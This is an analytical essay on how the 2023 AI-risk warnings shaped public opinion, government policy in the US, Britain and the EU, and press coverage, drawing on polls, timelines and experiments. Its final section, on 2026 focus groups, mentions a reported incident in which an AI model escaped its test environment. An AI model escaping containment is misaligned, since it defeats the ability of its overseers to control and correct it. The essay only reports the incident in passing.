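*Pause Giant AI Experiments* is an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. It also called for new regulators, tracking of the most capable systems and of large pools of computing power,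 watermarks on AI-made content, an auditing system, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

The signatories included Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The list eventually passed 31,000 names. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose companies would have had to pause, did not sign, and no leading laboratory paused. Musk had set up his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month, so he stood to gain if its rivals stopped.

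Company heads were already using alarming language. In April, Fortune collected examples from four of them, including Altman's remark that the worst case was "lights out for all of us".

Altman asked for licensing, not a pause, when he testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May. In his written evidence, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a capability threshold. He was more definite when Louisiana Republican John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would make if they were in charge. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Altman said he would create an agency that could grant and withdraw licences, make models pass tests for dangerous abilities such as copying themselves, and require independent audits.

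Altman told another senator that current models did not need a licensing scheme and that he had in mind systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks. The licences would therefore not have applied to the products OpenAI was then selling, and would have placed little burden on the company in 2023. Licensing can also protect established firms from new competitors. This is one form of regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry shapes rules for its own benefit.

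Not everyone in the industry agreed with Altman. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for risky uses of AI, such as in elections, and said existing regulators could enforce them. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI companies, supported a new agency and wanted a safety review before any wide release, like the one for new medicines. At least four senators, including the Republican Lindsey Graham, also supported a federal agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Two years later, Altman asked the Senate for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

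The third warning, the *Statement on AI Risk*, came on 30 May from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco. In a single sentence, the signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside such threats as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed this one, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Bill Gates and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 300 people had signed by the day of publication. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader of Meta had signed.

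The one-sentence statement proposes no law, regulator or pause. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the *New York Times* that a long menu of measures would have diluted the message. The Review also reported critics' claim that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes. The statement's brevity allowed company heads to sign it without accepting any particular rule. It also makes the statement's influence hard to trace, because there are no specific measures to look for in later bills.

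### What the polls asked

On 3 April, within two weeks of the call for a pause, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about it. YouGov first told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter citing "profound risks to society and humanity". Of the respondents, 69% supported the pause, 13% opposed it and 18% were unsure. The question contained an elite cue, since respondents learned who wanted the pause and why before they gave an opinion.

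Later that month the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults a more balanced version of the question, which said that "some" technology leaders had signed and that others disagreed. Support fell to 51% and opposition rose to 25%. The neutral answers, which 20% chose, probably explain part of the drop in support but cannot explain the rise in opposition. There were about five supporters for every opponent in YouGov's poll and about two in this one. A majority supported the pause in both polls, but its size depended heavily on the wording.

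Reuters and Ipsos polled 4,415 adults between 9 and 15 May, according to The Hill (2023). Of these, 61% agreed that AI could threaten the future of humanity, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure. Daily Maverick dropped the "could" in its headline for the Reuters report, *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans* (2023). The Center for AI Safety also dropped it in a press release that cited the result as a sign of "growing public sentiment", though a single poll cannot show growth. The poll ended the day before Altman testified and two weeks before the extinction statement, so neither could have affected the result.

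Two pollsters then put the statement to the public. On 2 and 3 June Rethink Priorities showed it to 2,407 adults from an online pool of research volunteers. To correct for the pool's make-up, the researchers estimated how answers varied with age, education, party and other traits, then weighted these estimates by the number of Americans with each combination of traits. They estimated that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed.

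In July, YouGov asked 1,001 voters the same question for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, and 70% agreed (*Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*). The reported margin of error was ±3.3 points, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the 11-point gap with Rethink Priorities' survey. The two surveys sampled different populations, and 12% of Rethink Priorities' respondents chose a neutral option. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) found that only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024 agreed with the same sentence.

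The 70% figure may overstate how concerned voters were. Agree-or-disagree questions are prone to acquiescence bias, and neither pollster tested for it. The statement also presupposes that AI poses some risk of extinction. A person who thinks the risk is tiny can still agree that preventing extinction should be a priority, especially when they don't have to give up any other priority.

The mention of pandemics and nuclear war probably adds to the problem. In 2023 Americans had recently lived through Covid-19, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had revived fears of nuclear war. The sentence presupposes that AI belongs in the same group as these dangers. "Alongside" is also vague, since it could mean that AI is equally important or only that it should be on the list.

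When people had to compare dangers, few ranked AI first. In Rethink Priorities' April poll, 4% picked it as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war and 8% for a pandemic. AI Impacts, a research project, reviewed surveys from the period and found that fewer than 1% of people considered AI the most important political issue.

Rethink Priorities' June respondents were not very anxious either. An estimated 68% of adults worried only a little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Half put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 15% or less, and the most common answer was around 1%. People could give these answers and still agree with the statement, because even a 1% chance of extinction would be a good reason to act.

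The comparison with nuclear war also put some people off. In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Moss and Sleegers (2023) asked a new sample to explain their answers. Among those who disagreed, 36% said other problems were more important, and many objected to putting AI on a level with pandemics or nuclear war. Several still thought AI needed monitoring. The comparison may therefore lower agreement among some people and raise it among others. A pollster would have to remove the comparison for a random half of the sample to find the net effect.

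The AI Policy Institute had an interest in finding high public concern about AI. In its press release, it said it would use polling to "pressure lawmakers to take action", and it gave two different figures, 83% and 86%, for the share of voters who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. It also acknowledged that AI was less salient than other political issues, and this is more credible because it went against the institute's interest.

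The Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* provides better evidence of a change in opinion. Pew surveyed 11,201 adults from a probability panel between 31 July and 6 August. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 38% in December 2022, while 10% were more excited than concerned.

Pew's results suggest that close attention to AI news was not the main source of the new concern. The share who were mostly concerned rose by 16 points among people who had heard a lot about AI and by 19 points among those who had heard a little. Those who had heard a lot were less concerned in both surveys. Still, people who had heard only a little might have heard mainly the warnings. All three warnings came in the eight months between the surveys, but so did the release of GPT-4 and the spread of ChatGPT.

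Rethink Priorities asked about daily worry in both April and June, so its polls were taken much closer to Altman's testimony and the extinction statement, one before and one after. The share of people who worried at most a little fell from 72% to 68%. A person picked at random from the June poll would have been more worried than one picked from the April poll about 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The two best-publicised warnings of the spring therefore had little visible effect on everyday worry in the short run, although people can come to see a danger as more serious without worrying about it each day.

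Support for regulation was already so high that the warnings could not raise it much. A poll by Harris and the research organisation MITRE in November 2022 found that 82% of adults supported government regulation of AI, and ChatGPT was released only on the last day of that month. In 2023, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, found that 91% of Americans agreed that AI needs careful management, 9 points more than in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey. Acquiescence bias, the tendency of respondents to agree with survey statements, inflates the 2018 and 2023 figures, but it should affect them about equally, so the rise is more informative than the level.

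Americans were less united on Altman's idea of a federal agency. In January, Monmouth compared the agency to the one that approves medicines and found 55% in favour and 41% against. In April, Rethink Priorities used nearly the same comparison and found 70% in favour and 21% against. The AI Policy Institute's July poll found 56% in favour, 14% against and 30% unsure, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*. The samples and answer options differed too much for these figures to show a trend.

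### Was it ChatGPT?

The release of ChatGPT is the main alternative explanation for what governments did in 2023. It also helped cause the warnings, since the pause letter was a reaction to the race that followed. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the Senate subcommittee, said the May hearing could not have happened a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness".

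ChatGPT and the warnings reached the United States, Britain and the European Union at about the same time, so comparing the three cannot directly separate the effect of one from the other. But the three were at different stages of making rules. If officials had drafted a measure before November 2022, neither ChatGPT nor the warnings can have prompted it. If they began work on it between then and 22 March 2023, ChatGPT is the better explanation.

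| Period | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ChatGPT | Congress orders a voluntary risk framework (2021); White House publishes an AI "Bill of Rights" (October 2022) | Government outlines light regulation by existing bodies (July 2022) | Commission proposes the AI Act (April 2021); member states' ambassadors add general-purpose AI (November 2022) |
| From ChatGPT to the pause letter | Standards agency publishes the risk framework (January) | Government announces a taskforce on large AI models (March) | Parliament's negotiators circulate duties for general-purpose AI (March) |
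| From the pause letter to the extinction statement | White House meets company heads (4 May); Altman testifies (16 May) | White paper (29 March); prime minister meets company heads (24 May) | Parliament's committees back duties for large models (11 May) |
| After the extinction statement | Voluntary commitments (July); Senate forums (from September); executive order (October) | Summit plan (June); Bletchley summit and safety institute (November) | Full Parliament votes (June); final political deal (December) |

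Many measures in the last two rows could be responses to either ChatGPT or the warnings, and their content helps indicate which. ChatGPT's visible problems in early 2023 were false answers, cheating at school, privacy and copyright. People who had only used the product had little reason to demand that governments track very large computing clusters or test unreleased models for help with biological weapons. Those measures more likely came from the warnings, or from the specialists who had influenced both the warnings and the officials.

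Italy's data protection authority, by contrast, was clearly responding to ChatGPT itself. At the end of March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It cited privacy law and a recent data leak, and its case did not depend on any warning about extinction. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes.

### The United States

The warnings influenced who spoke to Congress in 2023 more than whether it took up the subject. Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chairman of the Senate subcommittee, told Altman that the senators had wanted him there because he had been "very constructive in calling attention to the pitfalls". But Blumenthal's own reasons for acting were different. He regretted Congress's failure to regulate social media and described mass job losses as perhaps his biggest nightmare.

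President Biden and Vice President Harris had already discussed AI with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft at the White House on 4 May. On 21 July the White House announced voluntary commitments from those four companies as well as Amazon, Meta and Inflection. The seven companies promised to test models internally and externally before release, share information about risks, protect their models from theft and develop watermarks. Eight more companies joined in September.

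The commitments closely resembled Altman's requests in his written testimony, which included testing models internally and externally before release and publishing the results. He had also written that he looked forward to announcing "meaningful steps" with the administration. The company heads therefore probably influenced the content of the commitments as well as how quickly the White House obtained them. Altman also described months of such testing for GPT-4, so OpenAI was partly promising to continue what it already did. The commitments included no penalty for breaking them.

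The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, organised nine closed forums between September and December. Altman, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg attended the opening session, where Schumer asked whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI and every guest raised a hand. Only one of the nine forums was mainly about catastrophic risk. Others covered innovation, jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a "roadmap" that recommended at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and left most questions of regulation to the committees.

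In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license the developers of advanced general-purpose models. It is the clearest sign that Altman's testimony influenced Congress, but the idea may also have come from Marcus, who had recommended a safety review, or Graham, who had compared AI to nuclear power stations, which need a licence. Congress never passed the framework.

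Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October. He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make companies notify the government when they trained very powerful models and share the results of their safety tests. This applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, more than any model known at the time had used. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The pause letter had called for tracking both powerful models and large clusters, so this part of the order fits the warnings well.

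Other parts of the order had older origins. The sections on discrimination, workers and privacy continued the work behind the White House's 2022 "Bill of Rights", and the new safety guidance built on the risk framework that Congress had ordered in 2021. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, also told the Associated Press that the president had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI. Without the warnings, Biden would probably still have issued some version of the order, but it might not have included the reporting duties for future models.

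A president can revoke an executive order at any time. Donald Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

### Britain

Britain offers the strongest evidence that a warning prompted government action. On 29 March 2023, a week after the date on the pause letter, the government published a white paper that proposed no new regulator or law and left existing bodies to apply five general principles to AI. Officials had drafted it well before the letter appeared, so it is a fair guide to the government's plans before the warnings.

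On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street. Their joint statement listed existential threats among the risks they had discussed. Two weeks later, while Sunak was visiting Washington, his government announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. The summit was not in the white paper, and ChatGPT's popularity alone does not explain the summit's focus on frontier AI and catastrophic risk. Sunak quoted the whole extinction statement in a speech on 26 October, a week before the summit.

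Sunak had other motives for holding a summit. A summit gave Britain a leading role in technology policy after Brexit, and members of the European Parliament had already called in April for world leaders to meet about AI. The warnings probably gave him the theme and a reason to hold it soon.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, and of the EU signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. Several leading companies agreed to let governments test new models before release. These commitments were voluntary, and Sunak had said in his October speech that Britain would not rush to regulate.

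Sunak also launched the AI Safety Institute at the summit to test advanced models. It grew out of the taskforce on large AI models, which the government had announced in mid-March, before the pause letter. Ministers gave the taskforce £100 million in April and at first put much of the emphasis on building British capability in AI. In June they appointed Ian Hogarth as its chair. Hogarth, an investor, had published an essay that spring urging companies to slow the race to build "God-like AI". The warnings therefore seem to have turned an existing taskforce towards safety. The institute had no legal power to demand access to a model or block its release.

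### The European Union

The EU was the only one of the three to pass a comprehensive law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. It wanted to ban a few practices, such as social scoring by governments, and to impose strict duties on developers of "high-risk" systems, including those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at school. These developers would have to manage risks, check the quality of their data and allow for human oversight. Chatbot developers would only have to make sure users knew they were talking to a machine.

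The proposal regulated AI by its intended use, which left a gap for models with no single use. On 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the member states' ambassadors agreed on a text that would extend some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose AI, with the details to follow. The idea of covering such systems therefore did not come from ChatGPT or the warnings of 2023.

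ChatGPT made regulating general-purpose AI urgent, and the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act circulated draft duties for it in mid-March, about a week before the pause letter. On 17 April they and ten colleagues published a reply. They called parts of the letter too alarmist but shared its central concern, and promised rules in the Act for very powerful models. The reply is direct evidence that the warning reached the people writing the law, but they had started on those rules before the letter appeared.

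On 24 May, eight days after proposing an AI law in his Senate testimony, Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the threat two days later. On 14 June, the European Parliament approved its version of the Act, which included duties for developers of large models.

The warnings may have helped these duties survive the final negotiations. In November the governments of France, Germany and Italy, which were worried about their own AI companies, proposed to replace the duties with codes of conduct. The Parliament resisted, and the negotiators reached a deal in December. All developers of general-purpose models would have to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers whose models posed a "systemic risk" would also have to test them, reduce the dangers and report serious incidents. The law presumes such a risk when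 training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order, which was issued six weeks before the deal.

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had quoted the extinction statement in her annual speech that September. The Parliament had voted by then, so the statement could only have affected the last stage. It may have made the rules for the largest models harder to weaken, but the negotiators were also under pressure to finish before the European elections of June 2024.

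The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Most high-risk duties were due on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into products that already had safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices, were due a year later. Six days before the first high-risk deadline, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and moved the two deadlines to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The Commission had argued that companies could not comply in time because the technical standards were late, and businesses had lobbied for a delay. As a result, the high-risk duties at the centre of the 2021 proposal are due to begin more than two years after those for general-purpose models, which the proposal did not include.

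## What the press made of the warnings, and whether they changed minds

Officials heard the warnings of 2023 directly, in hearings and private meetings, but most other people could learn of them only from the news. The warnings' effect on the public therefore depended on how much journalists covered the danger of extinction and whether that coverage changed readers' minds.

### How much of the news was about extinction

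*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is a content analysis, a study that sorts a large set of articles into categories and counts them. The researchers retrieved the full text of 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published from January 2022 to October 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, found 16,312 that reported harms or possible harms, and summarised each one. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these summaries by hand to settle on a list of categories, and GPT-4o sorted the rest.

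Existential risks, which included extinction, loss of control over AI and AI that works against human interests, appeared in 7.2% of the 16,312 articles about harms, or a little under 3% of all the AI articles the researchers retrieved. Economic harms such as job losses appeared in 25.3% of the articles about harms.

GPT-4o made many mistakes in this task. The researchers kept only the six broad categories in which it found at least 70% of the cases they had identified by hand. If it missed 30% of the existential risks, the true share could be about 10%, but it also put some harms in the wrong category, so the true share could instead be lower than the measured one. Paywalls and dead links blocked about three-quarters of the selected articles, so newspapers that charge readers are probably under-represented.

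The same team's *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) covers 12,385 articles from six countries about harms. It used the same period and much the same method, so it is not independent confirmation. Its categories came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 existing lists of AI risks, and GPT-4o applied them much more accurately. Of the American articles, 20% covered the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, a category that includes extinction but also chatbots that work badly.

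Under that heading, left-leaning American outlets wrote about unreliable systems with weak safeguards, while right-leaning outlets wrote about extinction and loss of control over civilisation. In the 27-country study, too, existential risk appeared in 9.1% of right-leaning outlets' articles, compared with 6.8% of left-leaning outlets' articles. The news conservatives read in those years therefore gave them little partisan reason to resist the extinction warning.

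*Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) gives more recent figures from 6,006 articles that 500 leading outlets worldwide published between January and June 2026. Sanchis works for CARMA, which measures media coverage for corporate clients. The table compares the three sets of results.

| Study | Percentages are shares of | Jobs and the economy | Misinformation or deception | Bias | Extinction or loss of control |
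|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries, 2022–24 | Articles about harms | 25.3% | 18.5% | 13.0% | 7.2% |
| Allaham and colleagues, American articles, 2022–24 | Articles about harms | 37.3% (includes the environment) | 19.5% | 20.2% (includes toxic content) | Part of 20.0% (all safety failures and limitations) |
| Sanchis, January–June 2026 | Coverage of reasons to distrust AI | 20% | 19% | 5% | 13% (AI beyond meaningful human oversight) |

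The categories differ too much to show a trend, but economic harm ranked first each time. Sanchis's 13% probably overstates coverage of extinction, because a system can escape meaningful oversight without threatening humanity.

Opinion pages may have given the danger more space. Bruinsma and colleagues found 74 articles mainly about AI in the opinion sections of Swedish newspapers from January 2000 to October 2023. Three coders divided up the articles and judged whether risk was central to each argument. Long-term risk, meaning hypothetical scenarios or threats to human existence, was central to 11 articles (15%), and short-term risk to 31. After ChatGPT's release, articles on short-term risk increased more than those on long-term risk.

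Academics wrote eight of the 11 articles on long-term risk, and people from industry wrote or co-wrote the other three. Politicians wrote 14 of the 74 articles, none of them about long-term risk. The numbers are very small, and one mathematician accounted for four of the 11. Still, there is no sign that Swedish politicians took up the extinction warning in the newspapers in the months after it appeared.

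Like the earlier studies, these counts cover long periods and cannot isolate the response to a single warning. They also stop in June 2026. That September, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described mainstream media as "lit up with horror stories about rogue or ruinous AI", and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that people outside the labs increasingly heard the warnings as a safety alarm. Coverage of extinction may have grown a lot since the last count.

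### Company heads as sources

Journalists still relied heavily on the industry after ChatGPT's release. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined *New York Times* articles on AI from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted in them, 67% worked for commercial technology organisations. In Brennen's study of British coverage in 2018, industry supplied a third of the distinct sources, but the two studies counted sources differently. Barakat also noted that the newspaper called company staff "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert".

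A few company heads received most of the attention. In 2025 Altman had 33% of the coverage of AI leaders, Musk 27% and Amodei 4%, according to CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*. In the first half of 2026, Sanchis put Musk at 30%, Altman at 28% and Amodei at 17%. Sanchis attributes Amodei's rise to Anthropic's disputes with the American government over military AI and export controls. Amodei had already been warning about AI for years, so the public conflict seems to have brought him more attention than his warnings did.

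Much of this coverage was about subjects other than danger. Altman was in the news for raising money and signing partnerships, and Musk for merging his companies and for the behaviour of xAI's chatbot, Grok. In Sanchis's chart, chief executives made up 30% of the commentators and other senior executives made up 25%, although the report's summary says chief executives made up "almost half". Articles with comments from chief executives were more positive about AI than those with comments from any other group.

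Coverage as a whole was also more positive than negative. In CARMA's figures, 57% of articles were positive and 13% negative in 2025, compared with 47% and 28% in the first half of 2026. The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) rated 498 articles about AI in Danish companies by hand and also found 47% positive. But business stories tend to be favourable, so that sample is weak evidence of how Danish journalists covered AI's dangers.

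The tone of press coverage depends partly on who is speaking. Vicsek and colleagues (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, studied 208 articles from three leading American newspapers in the year before the boom in generative AI. The coverage was generally cautious, but more positive when only developers or sellers discussed their own tools.

### The charge of an "AI panic"

Some critics think the press did the opposite and spread fear. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher, calls this an "AI panic". Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, has long used "technopanic" for exaggerated fears of new technology. In Techdirt's *2024*, Weiss-Blatt argued that fear of extinction "took over the AI industry, AI media coverage, and AI regulation" in 2023. She blames campaign groups with rich donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways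 to do good.

The critics' evidence is mainly striking examples. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* begins with *TIME* magazine's June 2023 cover, which read "THE END OF HUMANITY". Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* objects that respected publications were printing the sort of alarm once found in tabloids, including a *TIME* essay about destroying rogue data centres by airstrike. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* goes back to 2022, when Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said the company's chatbot resembled a child of seven or eight. That story was reported worldwide a few months before many people first tried ChatGPT.

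Weiss-Blatt also objects to the weight that journalists and film-makers give to people who predict disaster. *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) criticises a documentary for treating the views of Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to kill everyone, as if they deserved equal weight. This objection could be right even if extinction rarely appears in the news.

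Extinction appeared in 7%, or even 10%, of articles about harms, which is too few to support the claim that it took over media coverage. But content analyses give a *TIME* cover the same weight as a short item in a regional newspaper, and an average over almost three years can hide a few weeks of intense coverage in the spring of 2023.

The total amount of AI news also grew enormously. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that almost any AI topic received more space after November 2022 than before. It found that coverage became more cautious and "even alarmist", and that articles mentioned government agencies and people in leadership positions more often. People could therefore have seen many more articles about extinction even though the topic's share of AI news remained small.

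Coverage can also be both alarming and led by industry. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* argues that the hype and the panic come from the same people, and gives Musk as an example. An executive who says a technology could end humanity is also saying that it is extraordinarily powerful, which may appeal to investors.

### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

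A related criticism is that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. *Nature* made this case in a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, goes further and compares AI companies with cigarette makers, who responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research. In this account, AI companies instead flood the debate with possible future dangers.

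*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms because it increases hype and investment and makes technology executives more prominent. The paper questions both whether the talk has these effects and whether they would distract from present harms. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and may also have caused the talk of extinction. Even if the talk did bring in money, that would not necessarily stop anyone from dealing with biased hiring software.

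Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether individual readers are distracted in this way. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody could take part twice.

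The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items came from real news stories, and ChatGPT rewrote them all in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content.

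Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how answers differed between people who read the extinction headlines and the control group. The p-values are adjusted because running many tests makes chance findings more likely.

| Outcome | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
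|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
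| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. Participants in every group of Study 3, including the one that had just read about extinction, thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

The only result that favours the distraction argument is the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harm in Study 2. It narrowly missed statistical significance after the adjustment, and the larger Study 3 did not reproduce it. The p-values in Study 3 imply margins of error of nearly 0.3 points on the ten-point scale. A fall of more than about 0.2 points in either perceived likelihood or impact is therefore unlikely, which is fairly good evidence against a large effect.

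However, the ratings do not measure attention very well. Asking people about immediate harms reminds them of those harms, and everyone in Study 3 rated both immediate and existential risks. Someone could rate bias as a serious problem when asked, yet think about it less often after months of news about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI policies in Study 2, but their main article does not report the result, so it does not show whether the headlines made anyone want more regulation.

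The experiments also did not measure effects on institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that talk of extinction could affect research funding and regulators' attention without changing ordinary readers' concerns. The evidence from 2023 is inconclusive, since catastrophic risk dominated Britain's summit but not Schumer's forums or the EU's AI Act.

### A survey at a Harvard event

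Five headlines convey little of the argument, and a long conversation might have more effect. Greg Kestin and Nate Soares surveyed the audience before and after a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares heads the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He made the book's case in a 13-minute talk. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

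In both surveys, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could carry on largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match the answers of 89 who completed both surveys.

The average answer, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which exaggerates the change because the ranges are so wide. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, six moved down and 54 gave the same answer.

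People new to the subject changed their minds most. The average rose by 12 points among the 15 people who had heard only a little about it and by three points among the 32 who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down. This fits Zaller's model, in which a new argument has less effect on someone who already has many considerations in mind, although the groups are very small.

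The audience was far from typical. People had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and 93% of them agreed with the extinction statement before the talk began. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% when asked a similar question without the assumption about companies. A sceptical audience might have reacted differently. People who found the talk unconvincing may also have been less likely to fill in the second survey.

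There was also no control group, so the rise could have come from Soares's arguments, from an hour spent thinking about the subject, or from a wish to give the answer the organisers seemed to want. Anonymity reduces that last problem but does not remove it. A comparison with people who had attended a talk on another subject would have helped. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers. The second survey came straight after the event, so it cannot show whether the change lasted.

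### Does it matter who gives the warning?

No published experiment appears to have tested the same warning of an AI catastrophe with different speakers, such as a company head, a scientist or a politician. Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 experiment came close by using quotations from Musk and Hawking, but the quotations differed in content. There is therefore no reliable estimate of how much more or less persuasive a warning is when it comes from a chief executive.

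The closest American experiment concerned AI's effect on the environment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 people a positive message, a negative message or nothing, and attributed the messages to either a scientist or a news outlet. Participants rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100. The negative message lowered the rating by 28.4 points when attributed to a scientist and by 30.4 when attributed to a news outlet. The source made no detectable difference to any of the many outcomes except preference for AI-enabled fridges.

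The messenger may still matter in other cases. Here, the news outlet was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions rested on the same authority, and neither source had anything to gain. The experiment also shows that a large change in beliefs can have only a small effect on policy preferences. The negative message changed beliefs about the environment by almost 30 points but raised support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies by only about five points on a scale of the same length.

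An experiment in China did include AI companies as a source. In April 2026, Meijuan Zhang showed 635 adults a mock social media post about a risk of AI, attributed to an AI system, scientists, a government, an AI company, traditional media or a popular science commentator (*Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, Zhang, 2026). The description of the dataset gives no effect sizes. With only about 106 people for each source, the experiment could easily have missed modest differences, and a company's post differs from a personal warning by its head.

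Focus groups offer some direct evidence on whether company heads' warnings persuade people. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In July, participants heard the argument that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

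For August, the firm replaced the three men's warnings with an account of a real incident in which an AI model had escaped its test environment. The new version persuaded people far more. But the firm also changed other parts of the script, including an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it did not assign people to the two versions at random. It wanted to find effective arguments for safety rules, not to measure the effect of each speaker.

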